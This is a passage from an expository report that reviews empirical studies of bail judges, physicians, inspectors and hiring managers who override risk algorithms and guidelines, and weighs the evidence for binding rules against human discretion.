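Emergency doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to test a patient for a heart attack. The test costs money, and if they don't order it, they may not find out whether the patient needed it. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used an algorithm to estimate each patient's chance of a heart attack and looked for testing decisions that didn't match the estimate.

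Mullainathan and Obermeyer used patients' later outcomes to tell doctors' mistakes from private information. Doctors tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and those patients did not benefit. They also left high-risk patients untested, some of whom later suffered serious harm or died. If the doctors had skipped the test because they could see that these patients were well, later harm should have been rare.

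The researchers checked this by using the fact that some hospital shifts test more patients than others. Patients don't choose which shift they fall ill on, so comparing shifts shows what extra testing does for similar patients. If doctors were right to leave high-risk patients untested, arriving on a shift that tests more shouldn't help those patients. It did help them, which confirmed that the doctors were making mistakes. This result also helps with a worry about preferences, since a doctor might reasonably skip the test for someone too frail for the treatment that would follow. If that were the usual reason, extra testing wouldn't have helped.

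Money alone can't easily explain why the same doctors test both too much and too little. A hospital that profits from tests has a reason to order too many, but not to miss the patients who need them most. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think the doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. If so, a cap on the number of tests would reduce waste but could also stop some high-risk patients from getting one. A rule based on predicted risk could instead move tests from low-risk to high-risk patients, as Currie and MacLeod suggested for caesareans. Currie and MacLeod's formula copied what doctors usually did, but this algorithm predicts heart attacks, so a mandate to follow it wouldn't automatically spread the doctors' mistakes.

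## Judges' overrides compared with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a mid-Atlantic city who were given an algorithm's recommendation, unlike the New York judges Rambachan tested.

The study covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the 15.5% of defendants with the highest risk scores for a new arrest, and release for everyone else. Judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released, overriding 18% of its recommendations overall. The recommendations still influenced judges, whose release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention.

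By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They usually decide before the hearing, using the written report on the defendant. The defendant then appears by video from the jail for a hearing that generally takes less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks no questions. The report therefore contains most of what a judge knows. Defendants count as released if they left jail at any time before their case ended, including by paying bail.

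### Comparing judges at the same release rate

A judge who jails more people will usually see less misconduct among those she releases, even if she is no better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare her with the algorithm at her own release rate, as in the ten-judge example. They calculate

misconduct rate of the people she released − misconduct rate of the people the algorithm would have released.

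This is the gain g with its sign reversed, so it is positive if the judge ranks defendants worse than the algorithm does. It is zero if she overrides the algorithm only to be stricter or more lenient.

The second rate can't be observed directly because of the selective labels problem. To estimate it, the researchers pick a cutoff and set aside everyone who scores above it. Because defendants are assigned to judges quasi-randomly, a judge who released all the remaining defendants would see the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that cutoff. Her skill wouldn't affect the rate, because she would make no choices within that group.

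Many judges released only some of the group, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a straight line and extended it to 100% release. Suppose, using invented figures, that misconduct is 14.4% for judges who release 85% of the group and 14.2% for judges who release 90%. The line falls by 0.2 points for every five-point rise in the release rate, so it reaches 13.8% at full release, which is the study's actual estimate for the cutoff that the city used. The researchers repeated this at nine cutoffs, five of which appear here.

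| Share of defendants the algorithm would release | Estimated misconduct among them | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% | 0.7 |
| 79.9% | 13.0% | 0.8 |
| 84.5% (the city's cutoff) | 13.8% | 0.8 |
| 92.1% | 14.2% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 14.7% | 1.0 |

The last row also gives the result of releasing people at random, since a random group misbehaves as often as defendants in general. The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judges. It doesn't assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order, an assumption that failed for the radiologists.

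### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or 15% of the average rate. An estimated 90% of the judges (standard error 6.1) did worse than the algorithm, and 69% (standard error 14.1) did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report these results in their 2023 working paper and repeat the 90% and 10% figures in the abstract of the later version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

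A real mandate would also have imposed the designers' cutoff, but in this city that would have raised the release rate only slightly, from 82.8% under the judges to 84.5%. On these estimates, a mandate would have cut misconduct among released defendants from 15.9% to 13.8%.

Angelova and colleagues estimate the cost of the judges' mistakes in two ways. If the algorithm had released as many people as the judges did, there would have been about 300 fewer offences a year, saving society about $2.8 million. If the city had instead released everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, the misconduct rate would still have been lower than under the judges. That would have been worth about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits.

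The larger figure supports ending detention, which doesn't require an algorithm. A lower misconduct rate also doesn't mean less misconduct, because more defendants would be released. By the study's estimates, about 170 more defendants a year would have committed misconduct, though at $2.8 million for 300 offences, the extra harm would be small compared with $58 million.

### What the better judges did differently

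In the raw results, 76% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm. But the average judge released only about 500 people, so her misconduct rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and many of the judges who seemed to beat the algorithm had probably been lucky. After a correction for the estimated role of luck in the variation between judges, the share who did worse rises to 90%. A second method of correction gives 92%. The 90% estimate implies that about six judges beat the algorithm, but the data are too noisy to identify them.

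Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The "high-skill" group contains the 19 judges who, given their results, had more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm, so it probably includes many who didn't beat it. As a group, they reduced misconduct by 1.5 points (0.7) compared with the algorithm, while the other 43 raised it by 3.5 points (0.5). The 1.5-point reduction is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the group using the same noisy results that they then averaged.

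High-skill judges and the other judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts in its formula. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, then estimated how much misconduct the predicted decisions would have led to. Both groups' predicted decisions were slightly worse than the algorithm's. But the high-skill judges' real decisions led to 1.7 points (0.7) less misconduct than their predicted ones, while the other judges' real decisions led to 2.8 points (0.5) more. Using private information seems to have improved the high-skill judges' decisions and worsened the others'.

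Some of this information was in the written report. The less skilled judges were more reluctant than the others to release people with an out-of-state address, even though it doesn't predict misconduct well. They also gave too little weight to an officer's note of an aggravating factor, which is a good predictor. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the high-skill judges attached less importance to race and gender, and more to mental health, drug problems and money.

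Angelova and colleagues also found evidence that judges react to other defendants' crimes, as the judge in this report's opening example may have done. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, her release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points (1.7) over the next four shifts. The drop was 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 for white defendants. Misconduct among those released hardly changed. The release rate fell by 5.6 points among less skilled judges and didn't fall among high-skill judges, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

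The high-skill judges also attached different conditions to release. In cases with the same risk scores, they ordered drug or alcohol treatment 9.3 percentage points (3.2) more often than the other judges, and supervision 12.8 points (5.8) more often. They also set cash bail less often. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of these judges may seem good at predicting it only because they set conditions that reduce it. A mandate that dictated only whom to release would still let them set those conditions.

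Judges' performance was fairly stable over time. For the 54 judges with enough cases, the researchers used the first half of each judge's cases to predict how she would compare with the algorithm in the second half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse than another's turned out 0.69 points worse on average (0.27). After correcting for noise, the correlation between predicted and true later performance was 0.64. Without the correction, the predictions explained only 8% of the variation in second-half results, which matters for any court that wants to base discretion on past results.

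Most of a judge's background also did not help predict skill. Experience, gender, race, party, a law degree and a career as a prosecutor did not predict it, but past police work did. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points (11.8) less likely to be in the high-skill group, and their misconduct rates compared with the algorithm were about 2.5 points worse than other judges'. All the traits together explained only 30% of the variation in measured performance.

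### How secure the estimates are

The claim that most judges do worse than chance is much less secure than the claim that they do worse than the algorithm. When the researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line, the share of judges who did worse than chance rose to 92%. When they stopped adjusting for the shift and date of each case, it fell to 41%. The share who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 87% and 98% in both of these checks and in a third, which extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge.

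The comparison with random release is sensitive to small errors in the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released. If that estimate is right, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved, then only about 9% of the people in jail would have misbehaved if released. That is lower than the 14% misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released on the algorithm's advice, even though the algorithm rated about four in ten of those in jail as high-risk. The 9% figure could be right if judges were jailing people for the wrong reasons. But an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change the 9% by nearly six points, so the people in jail could easily have been riskier than those released.

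The comparison with the algorithm depends less on the extrapolation. If the court had followed every recommendation, it would have jailed the high-risk defendants whom judges released, 29% of whom misbehaved, and released the low-risk defendants whom judges jailed. For the misconduct rate to stay at 15.9%, nearly 30% of those low-risk defendants would have to misbehave, about twice the rate among the low-risk defendants whom judges released. Judges would have needed considerable skill to identify such a group, and the extrapolation provides no evidence that they had it.

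The algorithm is a simple points system. Angelova and colleagues also built a machine-learning model from the same facts, using the method that Kleinberg and colleagues had applied in New York. This model lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

### When judges have other aims

A judge may seem to predict badly because she has a different goal, such as preventing violence even if more defendants miss court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated their comparison for different kinds of misconduct. They found that 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm for missed court dates, 89% for new arrests and 94% for arrests for violent crime. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

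Concern for racial equality, which might also lead judges to accept more misconduct, doesn't explain why those outside the high-skill group did badly. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, but judges with smaller gaps were more likely to be in the high-skill group. In each group defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

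These checks can't detect every aim a judge might have. A judge who released sole carers, as in Rambachan and Ludwig's example, would still look like a poor predictor. But such an aim should be fairly constant, so it wouldn't explain why judges became stricter for a few shifts after hearing about a crime committed by someone else.

Judges' aims matter more in sentencing, where the law lets them pursue several at once. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia judges began to receive risk scores for people convicted of felonies. The judges changed their sentences, but they also systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had other objectives. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

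In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), the notice of a talk by Stevenson, adds that the prison population did not fall, even though judges had explicit instructions that the tool was meant to reduce it.

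Risk and other sentencing aims are most likely to conflict when offenders are young. Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary, and the tool estimates their chances of reoffending at 40% and 20%. A judge who thinks young people deserve less blame may give the 19-year-old the shorter sentence. A researcher who measured only reoffending would count this as a mistake, even if the judge had estimated both risks perfectly. Strict compliance in Virginia would have meant longer sentences for young offenders, replacing the judges' aims as well as their predictions. Whether that lowers welfare depends on whether society agrees with the judges about how to treat young offenders.

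The bail study is better evidence about skill because the law lets bail judges pursue only one aim. That also makes its results harder to apply to decisions where a risk score covers only part of what the decision-maker should consider.

### A trial that favoured the judge

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic results. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the algorithm alone made worse decisions than a judge. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A second formula uses the scores to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit.

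The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests and gave the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases whether or not the judge saw the PSA, which recommended it in 36%. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (2.0), but didn't significantly reduce the judge's errors.

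The selective labels problem arises here too, but randomisation avoids it when the researchers compare the judge with and without the tool, because both groups of cases contain about the same share of harmless defendants. If the judge gave signature bonds to three more harmless defendants per 100 when the tool was available, the judge must have imposed needless bail on three fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the change in false positives even though they can't observe which defendants were false positives.

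The trial had no cases that were decided by the PSA alone, so it does not allow a direct comparison with the judge. If the judge gave a signature bond to someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, the person's later behaviour shows whether the judge was right. The outcome is missing only for the 8% of cases where the judge imposed bail against the PSA's recommendation. The researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases.

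Even in the best case for the PSA, following it would have led to significantly more needless bail. The number of people who got a signature bond and then misbehaved would not have clearly changed. If both errors count equally, the PSA was significantly worse than the judge at predicting who would commit a violent crime.

The researchers also varied how bad needless bail is compared with wrongly giving a signature bond. For violent crime, the data favoured the judge over the PSA if needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad. For missed court dates, it had to be at least 1.63 times as bad. At lower ratios the data didn't favour either side, and they didn't favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. In the introduction, the researchers claim a significant result for missed court dates with equal weights, but the 1.63 threshold doesn't support that, because equal weights mean a ratio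 of 1.

The data came from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call the analysis an illustration of their method. They reported these figures in October 2024 and published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They also gave Llama 3, a general language model that is now old, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose. It was also harsher than the judge and made more errors. Nobody had trained it to predict how defendants behave, so its results are weak evidence about algorithms built for that purpose.

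### Why the two studies disagree

The studies compare judges with algorithms in different ways, and the two tools also differ in how strict they are.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| The stricter decision | Detention | Cash bail |
| How often the tool recommended it | 15.5% | 35.9% |
| How often judges chose it | 17.2% | 25.4% |
| Basis of comparison | The same release rate for both | Each at its own rate |
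| Missing outcomes | Extrapolation across judges | Best and worst cases |

Angelova and colleagues remove differences in strictness, so they compare only how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues keep those differences, which makes their comparison more like a real mandate, but the PSA could then do worse than judges simply because it recommends bail too often.

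When the outcome is violent crime, error rates depend heavily on how often bail is recommended or imposed. About 5% of the defendants in the trial were accused of a new violent crime. If roughly that share would commit one on a signature bond, a tool that recommends bail for 36% of defendants must be wrong about at least 31% of all defendants, even if it ranks them perfectly. A judge who imposes bail on 25% could be wrong about as few as 20%. The PSA also recommends bail for people who may miss court or commit other crimes, and those recommendations count as errors when violence is the only outcome measured.

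Equal weights favour lenient decisions, since bail is then right only for people who are more likely than not to misbehave. With the same weights, the mid-Atlantic judges made about 29 errors per 100 defendants. The algorithm at the city's cutoff would have made about 24, and releasing everyone would have led to only about 15. The algorithm still does better than the judges on this measure because it is about as strict as they are, so the choice of weights alone can't explain the disagreement, and the difference in the tools is also needed.

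The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good, like the 10% of judges in the other city. The trial report doesn't separate results by judge, so it can't show whether skill varied. Cash bail also differs from jail, since some Dane County defendants paid and went home, whereas the mid-Atlantic study counts people who paid as released. Needless bail may therefore do less harm in Dane County than needless detention does in the other city, which would make the Dane County judge's advantage smaller.

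Dane County could test whether its judge or the PSA ranks defendants better by raising the PSA's cutoff until it recommended bail for only 25% of defendants, and comparing the two again. If the PSA did better at that rate, the problem would be the current cutoff, and a mandate with a more lenient cutoff might do better than the judge.

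## The evidence for binding rules

The strongest argument for mandates is that even if some judges and doctors beat the algorithm, the authority usually can't tell which ones, as in the mid-Atlantic city. If it can't identify them, or the cases they handle well, it has to choose between a mandate and full discretion.

How far a study supports this argument depends on what it measures. The average effect of all overrides shows whether a mandate beats full discretion. The effect of additional overrides, which researchers can estimate by comparing people who override often with people who override less, shows whether to restrict discretion, but not whether to abolish it. An authority that wants to exempt particular people needs to know how well the most skilled do.

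### Better predictions, same decisions

Accurate recommendations don't always improve decisions. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot in which two algorithms recommended which restaurants a department should inspect for hygiene violations. One algorithm used only each restaurant's average number of past violations. The other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and also used Yelp reviews. Both predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did, but the inspectors often overrode the recommendations, and the department's decisions did not improve.

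The inspectors were partly pursuing the department's other aims. One might choose a restaurant that nobody had inspected for years. But Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) reported, in an earlier draft with the same title, that the overrides didn't improve decisions on those aims either.

This evidence is about the average override in one department, so a few inspectors may have overridden well. It also doesn't show what would happen under a mandate, and mandates seem to be rare in this line of work. For the draft, the researchers interviewed 29 departments. Many had run similar pilots, and all of them still left people considerable authority over decisions.

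### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hire low-skilled service workers and had started to use a job test. An early abstract of the paper gives a sample of 131 locations, which introduced the test at different times. The data covered 300,000 hires, according to ERE's recruitment trade article *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*.

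The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed in the job, which testing increased by about 15%. Managers could still overrule the test, so the 15% is the benefit of its advice. Requiring managers to follow the test might have produced a larger or smaller gain.

Among managers with similar applicants, those who went against the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. Comparing managers with similar applicants matters because a manager with few high-scoring applicants has to hire some low scorers, and her hires may be worse even if her judgement is excellent.

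If managers overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those with the most private information would make the most exceptions, and their hires would be better. The actual result was the opposite, which suggests that many exceptions come from bias or mistakes.

In the first version of their paper, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that "firms can improve worker quality by limiting managerial discretion". NBER's summary of the research, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, goes further and reports that relying on test scores is better than managers' discretion at identifying workers who will stay longer. Hoffman and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract of the 2018 published version, where they draw a conclusion only about why managers often overrule the test.

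The caution is sensible, because comparing managers shows the effect of additional exceptions, and the first few may still be worth making. Suppose two managers each hire 100 people and make their most promising exceptions first. Each of the first ten exceptions gains the firm three months of tenure, compared with hiring the person the test recommended, and each later exception loses it two months. A manager who makes ten exceptions gains 30 months in total, while one who makes 30 exceptions loses ten. The manager who makes more exceptions has worse hires, just as in the study. But banning exceptions would leave the firm 20 months worse off overall, whereas limiting each manager to ten would leave it 40 months better off. (These figures are invented.)

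The study is therefore good evidence for restricting discretion in this kind of work, but weaker evidence for a mandate. Its results are averages, so they can't show whether some managers made many exceptions and chose well. Length of stay may also miss some of what managers want. A manager who preferred a fast worker likely to leave after a year would look like a poor judge of applicants.

### A stroke score that doctors often overrode

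The most detailed evidence for stricter adherence once came from a study of blood thinners. About one in four adults over 40 will develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke five times as likely. Doctors in the study period usually prescribed warfarin, which cuts the risk of stroke by about 68% but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding.

Doctors can use the CHADS2 score to decide who should get a blood thinner. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. US guidelines from 2006 and 2008 recommended treating patients with at least two points. These guidelines are closer to an algorithm's recommendation than most medical guidelines are, because they consist of a risk score and a cutoff. A 78-year-old with diabetes scores two, so the guidelines recommend treatment,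 though her doctor is free to disagree.

*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) examines how nearly 5,800 VHA physicians treated about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients between 2002 and 2013. The working paper was revised several times, and the figures in the rest of this subsection come from the July 2021 version.

The researchers wanted to know whether physicians departed from the guideline because they hadn't heard of it. They searched the physicians' notes for the letters "chads" and treated each physician's first mention as the date they began using the score. Almost nobody mentioned it before 2006, but nearly 70% had by 2013. The method surely misses some physicians who knew about the score without writing it down, but prescribing did change at the time of the first mention.

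Physicians' prescribing changed little after they first mentioned the score. The share of low-scoring patients they prescribed blood thinners fell by 4.9 percentage points, and the share of high-scoring patients rose by 1.6 points. Physicians still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so ignorance of the guideline explains little of why they departed from it.

To find out whether these departures harmed patients, Abaluck and colleagues needed to know how each patient would have fared with and without the drug. They couldn't learn this from VHA records, because each patient either took the drug or didn't, and physicians may have chosen sicker patients for treatment. The researchers therefore used eight trials that assigned blood thinners at random.

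The trials were too small to compare treated and untreated patients for every combination of age, weight, blood pressure and so on, so the researchers used a causal forest. This method repeatedly divides patients into groups that seem to respond differently to the drug, then compares treated and untreated patients within each group. It does this many times with different samples and combines the results to predict the drug's effect on each kind of patient.

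They tested the forest by training it on some trials and predicting the results of another. When it predicted that one patient's stroke risk would fall by one point more than another's, the real difference was about 0.82 points (standard error 0.23). But the forest couldn't predict who would suffer more bleeding from the drug, so they assumed that the drug raised everyone's risk of bleeding by the same 1.9 percentage points over a year, an assumption that later proved very important.

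On these estimates, giving the drug to every patient would prevent 745 strokes a year per 10,000 patients and cause 186 bleeds. The physicians treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.8% of the preventable strokes, the same share as if they had chosen patients at random. Treating the same number of patients but choosing those with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 59%, or about 69 more strokes per 10,000 patients. Choosing those with the largest predicted benefit would have prevented 62%.

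Strict adherence would have prevented 18% more strokes for the same number of bleeds, and the rule based on all the trial data would have prevented 24% more. Telling every physician about the score but letting them depart from it would have improved the ratio of strokes prevented to bleeds by only 1%. This is a strong argument for binding rules, because it suggests that people can lose nearly all the benefit of good advice when they are free to depart from it.

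Abaluck and colleagues also looked for signs that physicians were using valuable private information. The trials showed that some facts outside the score, such as body weight, affect how much a patient gains from the drug, but physicians' decisions hardly varied with them. The researchers then added records of falls, liver disease, alcohol abuse and other conditions that might justify withholding the drug, but these explained little of what the physicians did. They also cite a survey in which physicians overestimated the rate of brain bleeds from warfarin more than tenfold, and a study in which physicians changed their prescribing after a recent bleed in one of their own patients, much as the bail judges became stricter after hearing about a violent crime.

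The simulation measures the average effect of physicians' choices. Like the bail study, it keeps the number of people treated constant, so it compares rankings and leaves out the effect of imposing the guideline's cutoff. It also shows that a mandate can spread a guideline's mistakes. A later score, CHA2DS2-VASc, added vascular disease and made other changes, but it gave vascular disease too much weight and performed slightly worse than the score it replaced.

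### How the conclusion changed

The estimates changed from draft to draft, and the conclusion changed in 2025. The percentages below are the extra strokes prevented compared with the physicians' own decisions, for the same number of bleeds.

| Version | Strict adherence to CHADS2 | Best rule based on the trial data |
|---|---|---|
| July and October 2020 | 13% | 47% |
| July 2021 | 18% | 24% |
| November 2022 | 14% | 22% |
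| February 2025 | May do worse than treating patients at random | Depends on who suffers bleeding |

The first draft, from 2020, was called *Mastering the Art of Cookbook Medicine*, after critics' term for treating patients by recipe. Its figure of 47% came from a rule that chose the patients with the most strokes prevented per bleed, which required predicting who would bleed because of the drug. When the researchers considered only differences in stroke prevention, the gain was 38%. These figures were unchanged in an October 2020 revision under the new title. By 2021 the researchers had stopped relying on predicted differences in bleeding, and the best rule's advantage fell by about half. In the November 2022 draft, they still concluded that departures from the guideline generally made patients worse off, provided that the trial results applied to VHA patients and physicians weren't using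 relevant facts that the trials hadn't recorded.

*Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the drug causes the same amount of bleeding in everyone. In the VHA data, the patients who stood to gain most from the drug also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding without it (correlation about 0.4). If the drug multiplies a patient's existing bleeding risk, the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores may suffer the most harm as well as gain the most.

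Suppose, for example, that half of patients have high scores and an 8% risk of bleeding without the drug, while the other half have low scores and a 2% risk. The table shows what happens when 100 patients from each group get the drug.

| Patients treated | Strokes prevented | Extra bleeds if the harm is the same for all | Extra bleeds if the harm is proportional to existing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
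| 100 with high scores | 8 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 100 with low scores | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 100 chosen at random | 6 | 2 | 2 |

If the harm is the same for everyone, treating the high scorers prevents four strokes per bleed, compared with three for treating patients at random. If the harm is proportional to existing risk, treating the high scorers prevents only 2.5 strokes per bleed, so random treatment does better. A doctor who treated 160 randomly chosen patients would cause 3.2 bleeds and prevent 9.6 strokes, while treating the high scorers would prevent eight strokes for the same number of bleeds.

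The researchers compared a simulated population of physicians with the CHADS2 score under similar assumptions. None of the physicians did better than the score if the extra bleeding was unrelated to how much a patient gained from the drug, but more than 90% did if it was proportional to existing risk. Physicians appeared to weigh the risk of bleeding against the benefit, which the score doesn't do. The prescribing that looked random in the earlier drafts may therefore have been a reasonable attempt to protect patients who were likely to bleed.

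We can't determine from the trials which assumption is right. The drug caused somewhat more extra bleeding in trials where untreated patients bled more, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship. The trials also included few patients like the ones physicians worry about most. About 2.7% of untreated trial patients had a bleed, compared with a predicted 5.0% for VHA patients.

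A similar problem affects cancer drugs. Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025), in *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, found that serious adverse events rose 2.5 times as much after starting treatment for patients at the 90th percentile of risk as for those at the 10th. Yet the high-risk patients were only a quarter as likely to enrol in trials. This makes it more plausible that blood thinners also cause harm in proportion to a patient's risk, though different drugs can cause harm in different ways.

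Earlier drafts recommended stricter adherence, but the 2025 version warns that it may be worse than treating patients at random. The new version doesn't show that physicians were right, because its result depends on a medical fact that nobody has measured well. Differences in skill also matter little, since almost every physician should be free to override the score on one assumption and none should on the other. An authority would therefore gain little by working out which physicians are best.

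The 2025 version also doesn't find that discretion is better than every rule. Abaluck and colleagues designed a rule to do as well as possible under whichever assumption is worse for it. It treats patients who gain a lot from the drug, while keeping their average bleeding risk equal to that of all patients. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Chan's abstract of the same research, reports that such a rule may improve welfare significantly compared with what physicians do now.

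A hospital could also rank patients by how likely physicians in general would be to treat them. This cancels out some individual quirks while keeping what physicians collectively know about weighing the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding. Chan reports that this ranking performs better than strict adherence to the known guidelines, although Abaluck and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown that it improves outcomes in practice. A hospital could make either ranking compulsory, so the evidence against CHADS2 is not evidence against all mandates. But a hospital that had made CHADS2 compulsory based on the earlier drafts might have harmed its patients, and the harm would have been hard to notice. Currie and MacLeod found that depressed patients did worse when their doctors broke guidelines, but this result is also an average, so it can't show that doctors should follow every guideline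 equally strictly.

### What doctors do as patients

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish records to show that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, even though they might understand them better. Across 63 guidelines, patients who weren't doctors or close relatives of doctors followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. Doctors and their close relatives did so 3.8 percentage points less often than similar patients.

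Ignorance and poor communication therefore can't fully explain why people depart from guidelines. If they did, Finkelstein told MIT News, doctors and their families should have followed the guidelines most. The difference was also larger for recommendations with a weaker clinical motivation, as we would expect if people with access to expertise were choosing sensibly which advice to ignore.

The Swedish study is a useful counterweight to the hiring study, in which the people who departed most from the recommendations got worse results. In Sweden, the people who departed most had the best access to medical knowledge, so departures may not usually come from poor judgement. But the gap is small, and the study didn't link it to health outcomes, so we don't know whether the doctors' families benefited. Doctors may also be overconfident about treating themselves, or they may dislike taking pills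 as much as anyone else and feel freer to skip them. Stanford's *For Doctors, Taking Medical Advice Is Sometimes a Hard Pill to Swallow* mentions earlier research by two of the same economists, who found that people with a doctor in the family are healthier, but that could be for many reasons besides ignoring certain guidelines.

Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to observing experts separately from everyone else. But it doesn't measure the most skilled people separately, because it groups all doctors together and includes relatives with no training. It also concerns people's decisions about their own treatment. They know their own wishes and symptoms, while a doctor treating a stranger or a judge reading a file lacks such direct knowledge of the person affected.

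### Testing discretion directly

An experiment could measure the value of discretion without requiring a guess about what would have happened under another rule. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) point out that most firms let managers override data-driven tools because the managers might know something the tools don't. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* examines how giving merchants this power affects profit at a car-parts retailer. Comparing profits with and without overrides measures their average effect. A firm could also make the comparison separately for different kinds of product, then allow overrides only where they raise profit.

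Hospitals can't withhold doctors' judgement so easily, but they can compare its results with those of a trial. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, consider trials within a larger group of patients, some of whom receive usual care. Researchers can compare how patients do if everyone gets the treatment, if nobody does, and if doctors decide.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of patients have a stroke when everyone gets a drug and 14% when nobody does. If doctors chose whom to treat at random, the rate under usual care would be between 10% and 14%. A rate of 8% would show that doctors were giving the drug to patients it helped and withholding it from some it would have harmed. A rule to treat everyone would then cause more strokes.

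At a rate of 11%, doctors would be doing worse on average than the rule to treat everybody, which would support a mandate if the hospital had to apply the same policy to all doctors. But that average could include a few doctors whose patients had a rate of 8% and many whose patients did worse. To tell whether those few doctors deserved an exemption, the hospital would need results for each doctor, enough patients to rule out luck, and some assurance that different doctors' patients were similar.

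## Knowing when to override

A doctor's results without an algorithm are a poor guide to whether she should be free to override one. To override well, she has to recognise the cases in which she is more likely than the algorithm to be right, and even someone who is good at diagnosis can be bad at this.

Suppose an algorithm makes the right decision in 850 of 1,000 cases, and every error does the same harm. A doctor who sees its recommendations also notices a strong warning sign in 50 cases, and the algorithm is wrong in 40 of them. In another 150 cases she notices a weak sign, and the algorithm is wrong in 45 of them.

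| What the doctor overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Right decisions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Only cases with the strong sign | 40 | 10 | 880 |
| Cases with either sign | 85 | 115 | 820 |

The weak sign is useful private information, because the algorithm is wrong in 30% of the cases where the sign appears, compared with 15% overall. But the algorithm is right in 70% of those cases, so the doctor should follow it. If she overrides it whenever she notices either a strong or a weak sign, she gets 30 more cases wrong than she would under a mandate. A colleague who noticed only half of the strong signs and none of the weak ones would get 865 cases right.

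When all errors are equally harmful, the doctor should override only if the algorithm is more likely to be wrong than right. She can do this reliably if her confidence is calibrated, meaning that when she is 80% sure of an override, she is right about 80% of the time. In the example, she feels sure enough to act on both signs, although she is right 80% of the time with one and 30% of the time with the other.

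This doctor's overrides are right in only 85 of 200 cases, so a hospital that followed Meehl's advice to keep count would stop her from overriding. It would then lose the 30 extra right decisions that her best overrides could bring. The hospital would do better to have her record how sure she is each time and to count the confident overrides separately.

### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

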